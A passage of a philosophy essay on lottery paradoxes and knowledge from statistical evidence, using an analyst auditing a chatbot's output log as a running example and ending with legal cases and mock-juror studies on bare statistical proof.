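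Zhao objects to a version of safety that considers normal worlds instead of close ones. Given the company's plan, a win for Jimmy would be highly abnormal, so his belief passes that test too. The objection does not seem to affect Smith's own condition, which starts from the believer's evidence. Jimmy's evidence is that the company has advertised a lottery with one winning ticket. In the most normal circumstances where a company does this, it is honest and Jimmy might win. Ochoa Echeverria compares four accounts of why lottery beliefs lack justification, none of which relies on probability alone, and also thinks Smith's is the best.

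Whether the analyst has normic support for the belief that output 7 is clean depends on how a hit could have come about. A chatbot usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so a hit might just be an unlucky draw. If so, the analyst is in the same position as the computer's owner. But suppose the analyst also knows that the company runs a filter that deletes any text naming a poison. A hit would then mean that the filter had failed, perhaps because of a software fault, and the failure would need explaining. The analyst's evidence might now justify the belief, even if it makes the belief no more probable than the odds alone could have. However, if the filter is a model that misses a random 1 percent of hits, a failure needs no special explanation, and the analyst again lacks normic support.

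### Does the fact explain the belief?

Nelkin argues in a 2000 paper that the holder neither knows nor rationally believes that the ticket lost, because the holder can see that nothing connects the belief with the loss. The loss did not cause the belief, and the two have no common cause.

The idea goes back to Harman, who argued in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1973) that people gain knowledge by inferring whatever best explains their evidence. The best explanation of the score in the newspaper is that the Bulls won. But a ticket's loss explains nothing in the holder's evidence, which consists only of the odds.

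DeRose objects that this account is too narrow. Someone who has read about the Bulls' victory in the paper can know that a neighbour's copy reports it too, although the neighbour's copy doesn't explain what the reader's copy says. The natural repair is to allow a common explanation, since the same game and printing press explain both copies. The repaired account also fits the log. Suppose the company stores answers to common questions, and output 7 is a stored copy of an output the analyst has read and found clean. If the analyst learns this, they can know that output 7 is clean without reading it.

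Zhao defends a recent version called explanationism, which Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin have also developed. In its simplest form, it says that to know something is to believe it because it is true. The result of the draw explains the newspaper report, which explains the reader's belief, so the reader knows the result. Neither Kattie's loss nor Jimmy's explains why they believe they lost. But Cindy's low chance of winning helps explain why she believes her chance is low, so she can know that it is low.

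Zhao raises the most awkward case for this account. A boy, Tom, asks whether his father's ticket won. The father has checked and knows it lost, but to spare Tom's feelings he says only that the chance of winning was very low. Tom concludes that it lost. The loss indirectly explains his belief, but he doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost. Zhao replies that the truth must play a prominent part in the explanation, whereas here the father's wish to avoid disappointing Tom comes between the loss and the belief. That may be right, but an editor's decisions also come between the draw and a newspaper report, and Zhao gives no exact test of prominence.

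Beliefs about the future raise another problem, because tomorrow's sunrise can't explain why someone expects it today. Zhao answers that people first learn a generalisation that explains what they have seen, such as that the sun rises every day, and then deduce that it will rise tomorrow. They can likewise deduce that Sosa's rubbish bag will reach the basement, because a bag dropped down the chute does so under normal circumstances. A ticket holder knows only that the chance of winning is low, which doesn't entail that the ticket will lose.

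This reply works only if a snagged bag is abnormal in a way that a winning ticket is not. Otherwise a ticket holder could equally reason that tickets normally lose, so this one will too. Explanationism therefore seems to need something like Smith's distinction between the improbable and the abnormal.

The simple verdict is that the analyst doesn't know that output 7 is clean. The sample explains the analyst's belief, and the fact that output 7 is clean plays no part in that explanation. By analogy with Zhao's treatment of the sunrise, the analyst could know that output 7 is clean by first learning that the chatbot always refuses to give poison instructions. But the clean sample can't establish that it always refuses, so the analyst would need evidence of whatever makes it refuse.

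### Which possibilities matter, and to whom?

Nobody can rule out every way of being wrong, so some philosophers say that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. On this view, someone who sees milk in the fridge can know it is milk without checking that it isn't an imitation. Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner have more recently applied this approach to evidence in court. For a lottery, it is hard to say why a win is a relevant alternative when it is far less likely than many errors that people may ignore.

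David Lewis argues that a ticket holder doesn't know that they lost because some other ticket actually won, and a win for their own ticket would closely resemble that. DeRose replies with a lottery that will probably have no winner. A machine contains a numbered ball for each of a million tickets, but there is a 99 percent chance that it will pick none of them. The holder expects no ball to be picked, which doesn't closely resemble a win for their own ticket, yet they still don't seem to know that they have lost. Lewis's answer also has an odd result for the log. If another output were a hit, the possibility that output 7 is a hit would become relevant, so whether the analyst knows that output 7 isn't a hit could depend on an unrelated output that nobody has read.

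Stewart Cohen suggests that the possibility of a win is relevant because the holder's reason for thinking the ticket lost is statistical. Saying that a ticket has a 999,999 in a million chance of losing draws attention to the one in a million chance that it won. DeRose answers with a conversation in which a colleague reminds a newspaper reader that papers make mistakes and that the reader's evidence is only probabilistic, then asks whether the Bulls won. DeRose thinks the reader can still simply say yes. If so, drawing attention to a chance of error is not enough to destroy knowledge.

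Cohen's view is also a form of contextualism, on which the standard for knowing depends on the context of the person who says that someone knows, much as the standard for "tall" differs between children and basketball players. In an everyday conversation about holidays, the standard is low enough that we can truly say someone knows they can't afford a safari. By that standard, they also know they won't win the lottery. Once somebody mentions the lottery, the standard rises, and we can no longer truly say that they know either. Closure therefore holds within each context and seems to fail only because the context changes during the argument.

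This elegantly keeps all three claims in the puzzle, but Baumann doubts that attention to error can have such a large effect. He imagines a lottery in which a win is less likely than the end of the world in the next five minutes, and sees no reason why merely mentioning that chance should make knowledge impossible. He also notes that people discuss their own fallibility in ordinary conversations. If Cohen were right, they would have to deny much of their everyday knowledge each time they discussed it.

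Baumann offers his own contextualist account. Under strict standards, someone can know something only if they could be better or worse placed to judge it. Someone can judge what is in a fridge better by looking carefully than by glancing, but someone who understands a lottery can't improve their evidence about a particular ticket. Under looser standards this doesn't matter, so a friend can reasonably say, "C'mon – you know that you won't win the lottery!" Baumann accepts that closure fails under the strict standards, so he gives up more than Cohen does.

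Baumann's principle fits a lottery before the draw better than one after it. After the draw, the holder could improve their position by finding out the winning number, but until they do, they still don't seem to know that their ticket lost. The analyst could likewise improve their position by opening output 7, so the principle gives no reason to deny that the analyst knows, although the analyst's position is otherwise very like the holder's.

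If contextualism of either kind is right, a colleague choosing an example for a slide might say that the analyst knows output 7 is clean, while a safety reviewer looking for the one output that slipped through might say that the analyst doesn't know this, and both could be right.

### Perhaps the holder does know

Fallibilism is the view that people can know things on evidence that leaves some chance of error. Reed says in *Fallibilism and the Lottery paradox* that every fallibilist theory faces the lottery problem, because the justification for believing that a ticket will lose seems as good as the justification for standard examples of knowledge. One response is to accept that the ticket's holder knows it will lose.

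*Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* considers a lottery with 13,983,816 tickets, in which each ticket has a probability of 0.999999928 of losing. Engel argues that anyone who believes on this basis that their ticket will lose knows that it will, if it does lose. He keeps single-premise closure, so someone who knows they can't afford a safari can deduce, and thereby know, that they won't win the lottery. He suggests that this sounds wrong because it is much harder to know that one knows something than to know it. Most ticket holders and most epistemologists don't believe they know the ticket will lose, but they may still know it.

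Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne’s Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, reach a similar conclusion by answering Hawthorne's arguments. One of these arguments resembles Kyburg's paradox. If a ticket holder knows that their own ticket will lose, they would seem to know the same about every other losing ticket, and could combine this knowledge to work out which ticket will win. Hill and Schechter think the mistake lies in combining the knowledge, and see no reason to deny that the holder knows their own ticket will lose.

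Another argument is that the ticket has a chance of winning, and nobody can know something that has a chance of being false. Hill and Schechter reply that "a chance" has two meanings. It can mean that a win is consistent with everything the ticket holder knows, which is true only if the holder doesn't already know that the ticket will lose. Or it can mean that a win has a probability above zero, which is compatible with knowledge if fallibilism is true.

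Another argument against such knowledge is that if Mary knows her ticket will lose, it seems that she should sell it for a penny. That would be foolish if it is one of 10 million tickets for a $5 million prize, since it is then worth 50 cents on average. Hill and Schechter reply that people can't always act on what they know as if it were certain. Jill, who has just seen Jack in Providence, knows that he isn't in New York, but would not bet her children's lives on it. When less is at stake, people do rely on knowledge about lotteries. If Dan wonders whether he can afford a sailboat and mentions his lottery ticket, his friend can sensibly tell him that they both know he won't win.

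This is a good answer to the argument about selling the ticket, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between Bob's two lotteries. If the community prize is small, the chance of a misreading may be worth less than a penny, so Bob can reasonably throw that ticket away and keep the other. But suppose both prizes are $5 million. Bob's chance of having won each lottery is about 1 in a million, so on Hill and Schechter's account each ticket is worth about $5. Many people would probably still think it more reasonable to throw away the ticket whose number he had heard the announcer reject. Those who agree have a reason to think, as Smith does, that evidence can differ in kind as well as in strength, while those who disagree may find it simplest to say that Bob knows he lost both.

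If Engel or Hill and Schechter are right, the analyst knows that output 7 is clean, provided it is. But leaving it unread still isn't always sensible. If hits occur at a rate of 1 in a million and reading an output costs $1, the analyst should read output 7 before publishing it whenever a hit would do more than $1 million in harm.

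## Can one know that an improbable event is absent from a long series?

In an example from Jonathan Vogel, sixty golfers enter a tournament that includes a short but difficult hole called the Heartbreaker. Before play begins, a spectator thinks that surely not all sixty will make a hole-in-one there. The spectator seems to know this, although the only evidence is how rarely such shots succeed. The spectator would have believed the same thing if all sixty had been about to succeed, so the case also counts against the sensitivity condition.

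The case supports the analyst less than it seems to. The spectator does know something about a whole series of events that nobody has observed, but "not all will" is a very different claim from "none will". As the number of golfers grows, the first becomes more probable and the second less probable. Suppose each golfer independently has a 1 in 2,500 chance of a hole-in-one. With sixty golfers, the chance that all succeed is about 10^(−204), and the chance that at least one does is 2.4 percent. With 6,000 golfers, the chance that all succeed is far smaller still, but the chance that at least one does is 91 percent.

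The analyst claims outright that none of the outputs was a hit, and that claim is more likely to be false the longer the log is. Vogel's claim would correspond to saying that not every output in the log is a hit, which the analyst could establish by reading one output that is not a hit.

### A thousand coins

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, in *Knowing Against the Odds*, describe a row of a thousand fair coins. Someone will flip them in order and stop as soon as one lands heads. An observer knows these rules. The flipping hasn't started, but the second coin will in fact land heads. The flipper will reach coin 1,000 only if the first 999 coins all land tails, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10^300. So the observer seems to know that the flipper won't reach coin 1,000.

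The observer doesn't know that the flipper won't reach coin 1, because the flipper will reach it. So some coin in the row must be the first that the observer knows the flipper won't reach, even if "know" is too vague for anyone to say which. Suppose it is coin 21.

1. The observer knows that the flipper won't reach coin 21.
2. If coin 20 landed tails, the flipper would go on to coin 21. The observer can therefore deduce that coin 20 won't land tails.
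3. Coin 21 is the first coin that the observer knows the flipper won't reach. For all the observer knows, then, the flipper will reach coin 20.
4. The observer therefore knows that a particular fair coin won't land tails, without knowing that it will stay unflipped.

This is hard to believe. If someone might flip a fair coin, then surely it might land tails. The argument also works for coins heavily biased towards tails, if the row is long enough. The observer would then know that a coin won't land tails even though it almost certainly would if anyone flipped it.

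One could avoid the conclusion by denying that the observer knows anything about coin 1,000. Dorr and colleagues think this would rule out too much everyday knowledge. Their example is a leaf on a maple that sheds all its leaves every winter. People seem to know that the leaf will be gone by February. Yet at any time, a leaf still on the tree will probably stay there for the next hour. There must be a first hour by the end of which someone knows that the leaf will have fallen, even though a leaf still there at the start of that hour would probably survive it. Anyone who denies knowledge about the coins should presumably deny it about the leaf too. Saying that people have only justified beliefs about such things doesn't help, because the same argument applies to justified belief.

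Rejecting the deduction in step 2 is no more attractive. It is a single short inference from rules that the observer knows.

Dorr and colleagues accept the conclusion and keep a weaker principle: if someone is in fact going to flip a fair coin, nobody knows beforehand that it won't land tails. The example is consistent with this principle, because the flipper will reach only coins 1 and 2, and the observer doesn't know how either will land. But the observer can't know that they know about coin 20. If they did, they could use the weaker principle to deduce that the flipper won't reach it. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can know things without knowing that they know them.

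The conclusion may sound worse than it is because people naturally picture coin 20 already in the flipper's hand, when its chance of landing tails is one half. Before the flipping starts, the chance that coin 20 will be flipped and land tails is 1 in 1,048,576. That is the same event as the flipper reaching coin 21, so someone who tolerates an error chance of up to 1 in a million would draw the line at coin 21 and find nothing odd about it.

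The coins seem to show that one can know that a sufficiently improbable run won't occur in a single row. But if 100 million people each had a row and followed the same rules, about 95 of them would reach coin 21. An observer who knew of each person separately that they wouldn't get that far would face the same problem as the analyst with a log of 100 million outputs.

### When many known things are improbable together

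In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that this difficulty threatens ordinary knowledge. According to quantum mechanics, a falling marble has a tiny chance of passing straight through the floor. Someone who drops a marble still seems to know that it will land on the floor. But so many people could drop marbles at once that at least one marble would probably go through, even if in fact none did.

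If one person knew where each marble would land and could combine this knowledge, that person would know that all of them will land on the floor, even though that outcome is very improbable. One could block this conclusion by rejecting the conjunction principle for knowledge, so Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio give another argument that relies on the safety condition and doesn't combine anyone's knowledge.

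1. If each person knows that their own marble will land on the floor, none of them could easily be wrong. No marble goes through the floor in any possible world close to the actual one.
2. At least one marble has a high chance of going through, and whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen. So a marble does go through in some close world.
3. These claims conflict, so at least one person doesn't know. But everybody has the same evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that some know and others don't. Apparently nobody knows.

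The result is strange because it makes a person's knowledge of their own marble depend on how many strangers have dropped theirs. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think a similar problem arises for past events, for instance if each marble fell a minute ago where nobody could see it.

The marble example can be restated using the analyst's log. Suppose the chatbot produces hits at a rate of 1 in a million, and the company assigns each of the 99 million unread outputs to a different employee. Nobody has opened their output yet, and each employee believes theirs is clean. By extraordinary luck, all of them are right. The argument implies that none of them knows their output is clean. Many people would accept this about the employees, because they are so similar to lottery ticket holders, but would resist it about the marbles.

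Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three ways for a defender of safety to resist it. One is to allow that people can know something even if they are wrong about it in a small proportion of close worlds. Each employee could then know that their output is clean, and a ticket holder could know that their ticket lost, which Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think might be welcome. But this would also count some lucky guesses as knowledge. They describe a pyromaniac who expects a match to light because it is dry and that brand has always lit before. Friction fails to light this match, but a freak burst of radiation does. The pyromaniac is right in the actual world and most close ones, but doesn't seem to have known that the match would light.

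Another way is to judge each belief separately, giving special weight to its subject matter. Each person could then know that their own marble will land on the floor, whatever other people's marbles might do. The belief that every marble will land on the floor would carry a much greater risk of error, so nobody could come to know it just by combining the individual beliefs. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this a serious option, although it sacrifices the conjunction principle. It would allow knowledge about single outputs in the log, but not knowledge that the rare output never occurred, which is roughly the result of Kyburg's treatment of belief.

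### Williamson's reply

The remaining option is to deny that whatever has a high chance of happening could easily happen. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety depends on which possible worlds are close, not on probability. If each marble lands on the floor in every close world, then all the marbles land on the floor in every close world. Someone who competently combines their knowledge about each marble can therefore know that all of them will land on the floor, however improbable that is. Williamson concludes that we can avoid scepticism without giving up the conjunction principle.

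Williamson points out in his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* that the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, which seems fair. Williamson (2014) adds that people who overlook the possibility of improbable knowledge may find scepticism more plausible than they should.

If Williamson is right, somebody could in principle know that the analyst's log is clean even though the chance of that was 10^(−43). But they would first have to know, for each individual output, that it is clean. If the chatbot chooses its words partly at random and sometimes gives poison instructions, a hit was presumably a close possibility for at least some of the outputs. The analyst would then not know that those outputs are clean, and so could not combine knowledge of the individual outputs into knowledge that the whole log is clean.

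Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio worry more generally that the reply separates safety from danger. If a climber has a high chance of dying on a route, it is hard to see how the climb could be safe, and comparisons like this made the safety condition attractive in the first place.

They also describe a case that suggests improbable knowledge would be hard to share. Suzy carries out a million deductions in a row, each with a 1 in a million chance of a mistake that she wouldn't notice. She makes none, so she seems to know her conclusion. John overhears the result and knows how error-prone such a long chain is. The chance of at least one mistake was about 63 percent, so he doesn't seem to know the conclusion, although his belief is true in exactly the cases where Suzy's is. An analyst who combined 99 million beliefs would be in Suzy's position, and a colleague who heard only that the log was clean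 would be in John's.

### Believing that nothing very abnormal has happened

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) try to preserve ordinary knowledge without letting anyone know something improbable. They rank the possibilities that fit a person's evidence by how normal they are. Their guiding idea, as they put it in the later paper *Belief revision normalized*, is that people are entitled to believe that their circumstances "aren't especially abnormal". Smith's normic support also involves normality, but for Smith an abnormal event is one that needs a special explanation. Goodman and Salow instead define normality by probability, relative to whatever question people are discussing.

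To work out what someone may believe, one lists the possible answers to the question from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 99 percent. Equally probable answers go on the list together. The person may believe that the true answer is on the list. If the true answer is one of the most probable, they also know this.

If someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, an observer with a 99 percent threshold may believe that this will happen within seven flips. In the row of a thousand coins, coin 8 is the first that the observer may believe the flipper won't reach. After the observer sees one tail, the same calculation gives seven more flips, or eight in all. The observer then has to drop the belief that seven flips would be enough, although nothing has contradicted it.

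The theory handles accumulated risk by making belief depend on the question. Suppose ten people each flip a coin once per round until it lands heads, and the threshold is 95 percent. If the question is how many rounds it will take for everyone to finish, one may believe that it will take between two and eight. If the question is how many tails there will be in total, one may believe only that there will be at most 19. Someone can know many things, each relative to a different question, without knowing them all relative to any single question.

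*Epistemology Normalized* (Goodman and Salow 2022) compares this theory with one on which normality has many separate dimensions. In its example, Bjorn weighs himself and takes his temperature. A badly wrong scale shouldn't stop him from learning his temperature from a working thermometer. On the multi-dimensional theory, if things are normal on every dimension, Bjorn knows that nothing bizarre has happened on any of them. With hundreds of dimensions, he may then know something improbable.

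The two theories diverge as the log grows. Suppose the analyst knows that hits occur at a rate of 1 in 1 billion, asks how many hits the log contains, and uses a threshold of 99 percent. For the multi-dimensional theory, suppose also that each output is a separate dimension and that a hit counts as bizarre. The last two columns show how many hits the analyst may believe the log contains.

| Outputs in the log | Chance that the log is clean | Theory based on probability | Multi-dimensional theory |
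|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99% | None | None |
| 100 million | 90% | None or one | None |
| 1 billion | 37% | At most 4 | None |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 3 to 18 | None |

On the multi-dimensional theory, the analyst may claim outright that the log contains no hits, however large the log is. On the theory based on probability, the analyst may believe this for the smallest log, but must drop the belief at 100 million outputs and should believe that hits occurred at 10 billion. This seems a strong reason to prefer the probability-based theory for claims about logs, although Goodman and Salow say they have no settled view.

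What the analyst may believe still depends, awkwardly, on how the question is worded. Suppose the analyst with 10 billion outputs asks exactly which of them are hits instead of how many. "None of them" is then the single most probable answer, as under Lin and Kelly's rule. The list therefore has to include it, and the analyst may believe only that there are at most 18 hits. So the analyst may believe that a hit occurred when asking "how many?" but not when asking "which?". Goodman and Salow acknowledge that they still need to explain how a conversation settles which question is being asked.

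Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, raises a similar point as an objection. With a threshold of 90 percent, the theory allows him to believe that 100 flips of a fair coin will produce between 42 and 58 heads. Suppose such flips decide a lottery, and each ticket matches one exact sequence. Smith's ticket has a sequence with 59 heads and his friend Bruce's has one with 58. Smith could then believe that his own ticket will lose but not that Bruce's will, so it would seem sensible to pay Bruce to swap, which would be silly because the two tickets have the same chance of winning.

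Goodman and Salow could reply that the question is now which ticket will win, and that relative to this question Smith is not entitled to rule out any ticket. But then Smith loses his belief about the number of heads as soon as he has a use for it.

Smith tentatively prefers the view that nobody is entitled to believe outright even that 100 fair coins won't all land heads, only that this is overwhelmingly likely. If luck alone decided who made a hole-in-one, the same would presumably apply to the belief that Vogel's golfers won't all make one. Smith recognises that some people will find this too sceptical, and the golf case suggests that they have a point.

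### Is a clean sample more like a lottery or a rubbish chute?

The odds in a lottery or a fair coin toss are known in advance, but the analyst has to learn the rate from the sample. In this respect, the analyst is more like the resident in Ernest Sosa's example, who seems to know that a bag dropped down the rubbish chute will soon reach the basement. The resident has no figure for how often bags snag on the way down, only experience of bags that arrived.

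This may explain why the resident seems to know more than a ticket holder. A ticket holder knows that some ticket can win, and hearing about other losing tickets doesn't change that. The resident doesn't know that anything in the chute could catch a bag, and each bag that arrives is a little more evidence that nothing does.

A clean sample can work in the same way, because it is evidence about whether the chatbot produces hits at all. Goodman and Salow give a simple model. A bag contains one fair coin and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking and flips it 100 times, and it lands heads every time. From this sample they can know that the coin has two heads, and so that it will never land tails, however many more times it is flipped.

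It works because there were only two coins in the bag, and the fair one would almost certainly have landed tails at least once. The analyst's clean sample would be similarly convincing if the only alternative to a rate of zero were 1 in 100,000, but not if it were 1 in 10 million.

Dorr and colleagues suggest a principle about inference which implies that the analyst can't come to know that the log is clean just by inferring it from a clean sample, unless the analyst can rule out beforehand that the sample will be clean while the log contains a hit. A log with a single hit would give a clean sample 99 times out of 100, so the clean sample doesn't provide this knowledge unless the analyst already has some reason to exclude such a log. It is much easier to know that the log contains fewer than 1,000 hits, because a sample would miss 1,000 hits only once in 23,000 times, and the analyst might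 reasonably rule that out in advance.

Goodman and Salow reject the principle. In their example, the person may be unable to rule out beforehand that the coin is fair and will land heads 100 times, yet can learn from the flips that it has two heads. But their theory doesn't support the unqualified claim that the event is absent either, because it requires a high probability, which a clean sample can't establish without a suitable prior.

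Unlike Sosa's resident, the analyst has a random sample. A resident who drops only small kitchen bags has little evidence about what would happen to a neighbour's broken umbrella. Random sampling gives every output in the log the same chance of selection, so the analyst can generalise to the unread outputs without assuming in advance that they resemble the ones read.

However, the resident claims to know only that one bag will arrive. Suppose a building manager has watched a random million of 100 million bags arrive and says that none of the 100 million got stuck. This evidence fits a smooth chute only slightly better than one with a loose rivet that catches one bag in 10 million, and watching another million bags would barely help distinguish the two. The manager would learn more by looking for a loose rivet, and the analyst might likewise learn more by finding out what, if anything, prevents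 the chatbot from giving poison instructions.

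## Do courts and ordinary people accept bare statistics?

A court often has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has, unlike the building manager, who can look for a loose rivet before saying anything about the chute. In a civil case, such as a claim for damages, the person suing usually has to show only that the claim is more probable than not. Odds alone can meet that standard, but most philosophers and legal scholars who have written about such cases think they should not be enough to win.

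### Three cases and a real bus

Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, describes three standard examples.

- The gatecrashers: 1,000 people are in their seats at a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, who has a 50.1 percent chance of not having paid.
- The Blue Bus: A bus hits a car late at night. The driver of the car can prove only that the bus was blue, and that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in the city.
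- The prisoners: A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, then comes out and mixes with them. Each prisoner has a 96 percent chance of being guilty.

The first two claims are more probable than not. The prisoners would face a criminal trial, where the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. That standard has no official number, but *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of the judges put it at 95 percent or less. By those judges' standard, a jury could convict any of the 25 prisoners, including the one who hid.

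The bus example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which a Massachusetts court decided in 1945. Mrs Smith showed that a carelessly driven bus on Main Street had harmed her, and that the defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. The court conceded that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim, but ruled for the company because it required an actual belief in the defendant's liability. As Thomson points out, Mrs Smith's evidence contained no statistics; later writers added the percentages.

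### Why might a verdict need more than odds?

Thomson uses a cleaner version of the bus case. A taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six of every ten taxis, and the victim couldn't see its colour. Thomson thinks people feel that the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal link to Red Cab's guilt. If the taxi looked red to a witness, that would be such evidence, because the taxi's colour would explain how it looked. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also count, because it would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither explains the accident nor is explained by it.

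Statistics can have the right kind of causal link, so the distinction is not between numbers and other evidence. If a company's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson compares the jury to someone who believes, because of the odds, that a friend's lottery tickets will lose. If the belief is true, it is true only by luck, however many tickets there are. A jury that convicted by tossing a coin would act unjustly even if the defendant was guilty, and Thomson suspects that a jury relying only on odds does something similar. A guarantee would remove the luck, and a causal link can provide one.

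But witnesses make mistakes. Thomson accepts that a civil jury need only think it more probable than not that it has a guarantee. A witness who is right 60 percent of the time could meet that standard, and Red Cab would then run the same 40 percent risk of paying for someone else's accident. Krauss objects that even if knowledge requires a causal link, nobody has shown that a verdict does. Thomson admits to finding it very hard to say why evidence like the witness's testimony makes people less reluctant to hold Red Cab liable.

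David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a more practical reason for courts to reject bare statistics in 2012, which Krauss summarises. One spectator's conduct makes almost no difference to the proportion who paid. If courts relied on that proportion, paying at the gate would give no protection against losing a lawsuit, so an opportunist might as well climb the fence. They start from the sensitivity condition on knowledge, but they care about it because of its effect on behaviour.

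This argument seems weaker on inspection. Suppose admission costs $1. If courts make every spectator pay because of the odds, honest spectators pay $2 in total and gatecrashers pay $1. If courts make nobody pay, honest spectators pay $1 and gatecrashers pay nothing. Climbing the fence therefore saves $1 under either rule. Courts that refuse to rely on the odds could still improve behaviour indirectly, by giving organisers a reason to issue tickets.

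Martin Smith applies his idea of normic support to trials. If a reliable witness wrongly identified a bus as a Blue Bus, the error would need an explanation, such as a hallucination or a rival company's disguised bus. If the bus belonged to the company with the smaller share of the traffic, that would need no special explanation. Smith therefore thinks the testimony can prove liability even though market share cannot.

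Smith's rule would block a conviction based only on a DNA "cold hit", in which police find a suspect solely because the suspect's DNA matches a sample from the crime. An innocent person could match by chance, and that would need no special explanation. Courts generally allow such convictions. Smith acknowledges the conflict and says it could be a reason either to criticise the convictions or to look for another rule. Enoch and Fisher have suggested that the suspect's guilt is the best explanation of the match, which would distinguish DNA from the bus company's market share.

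Sarah Moss argues that a defendant has a right to a verdict based on knowledge. That looks too strict for civil cases, where a jury may be far from certain. Moss answers that people can know probabilities as well as facts, so a civil jury must know that the defendant is probably liable. A jury could be 80 percent confident that a Blue Bus hit the car and still not know that one probably did. Krauss replies that Moss gives no good reason to believe in this right, and that it doesn't appear in the model instructions for civil juries in several federal circuits. Its absence there is weak evidence, since a moral right could exist without being in the instructions, but Krauss is right that the requirement needs its own argument.

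Lara Buchak's account appeals to blame. She holds that blaming someone requires believing that they did wrong, and that statistics often produce only a high degree of confidence. Krauss answers that civil trials need not assign blame in this sense. According to one prominent theory, for example, the purpose of accident law is simply to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

### The case for statistical proof

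Krauss argues that trials exist mainly to find out what happened, so all relevant evidence should count unless there is a strong reason to exclude it. Refusing statistical proof harms victims. If 100 drivers brought cases like the Blue Bus, finding for all of them would produce about 20 wrong verdicts, while finding against all of them would produce about 80. Krauss also thinks anyone at risk of a wrongful conviction would want errors to be rare, and doubts they would care whether the error happens in a nearby possible world.

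Daniel Shaviro makes a similar point about the prisoners in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. A conviction based on an eyewitness also carries a risk of error, but nobody can calculate it so precisely. Shaviro suggests that the 4 percent risk in the prison yard may simply be more obvious, which hardly supports a strong moral distinction between the two cases.

Courts also accept statistics more often than philosophers tend to assume. Krauss gives several examples:

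- Appeal courts have consistently rejected the argument that a DNA match alone cannot support a conviction.
- When patients could not show which manufacturer made the drug that harmed them, courts have made each manufacturer pay in proportion to its market share.
- In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court let workers at a meat plant rely on average times from a sample to show that their employer had underpaid them for putting on and taking off protective gear.

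Jonathan Koehler's study of court decisions suggests that judges are more willing to accept statistics when better evidence could not exist. This might explain why the rodeo organisers, who could have issued tickets, get less sympathy than the patients.

Evidence from DNA matches and other rare features needs careful interpretation, because many people may share even a very rare feature. Thomson imagines a witness who saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder. One man in 10 million has all four features, and the defendant has them. But if there are a billion men in the world, about 100 fit the description, so without other evidence the chance that the defendant did it is about 1 percent.

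If courts accepted the odds in every gatecrasher case, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators separately and win every time, collecting $1,000 when the gatecrashers owe them only $501. This has the same structure as the lottery paradox, because each verdict would be more likely to be right than wrong, but everyone would know that 499 of them were mistaken.

Krauss suggests making each spectator pay in proportion to the probability that they gatecrashed, which would be 50.1 cents. The organisers would recover exactly what the gatecrashers owe, but gatecrashers would pay too little and honest spectators too much. Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, also supports proportional damages, but only in certain cases with several defendants. Otherwise, Kaye would ordinarily make the single most likely defendant pay everything, even if that defendant is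 less than 50% likely to be responsible.

### What do mock jurors decide?

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people share the reluctance to rely on odds. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the design. Participants read about Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind and is suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only the Blue and Grey companies use the road. In one version, investigators compare tyre tracks from the dog with ten buses from each company. The tracks match 80 percent of the Blue buses and 20 percent of the Grey ones. In another version, an attendant at a nearby weigh station recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and such records are correct 80 percent of the time.

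Both groups put the probability that a Blue bus killed the dog at about 80 percent, but participants who read about the attendant were far more likely to find the company liable. Psychologists call this the Wells effect. The philosopher Lewis Ross cites it as evidence that people who aren't philosophers share this intuition.

Wells proposed that evidence affects a verdict only if a juror's belief about the facts would also change what they believe about the evidence. If a juror decides that a Grey bus killed the dog, they have to conclude that the attendant's entry was wrong. But they can accept the tyre-track figures whichever company they think was responsible.

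*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested this and other explanations. According to Tripp, the results counted against Wells's proposal. The study also found that people accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so the effect does not depend on trusting a person. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily picture the defendant being innocent. When the tracks match two Grey buses, they can easily picture one of those hitting the dog. But direct measures of what participants imagined accounted for only part of the effect.

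The reluctance also fades as the probability rises. Ebert and colleagues report that when Wright and others (1996) gave mock jurors purely statistical evidence, 30 percent found the defendant liable when the probability was 80 percent, and 63 percent did when it was 99.9 percent. If everyone thought statistics were the wrong kind of evidence for a verdict, a higher probability should have made no difference, so at least some of the jurors seem to have thought 80 percent was too low.

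### What do people say that someone knows?

In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri asked about knowledge instead of verdicts. They recruited Americans online and gave each one a short story in which a character forms a true belief. Participants said whether the character "knows" or "only believes" it. The table gives the percentage who chose "knows".

| Belief in the story | Participants | Based on odds or group figures | Based on other evidence |
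|---|---|---|---|
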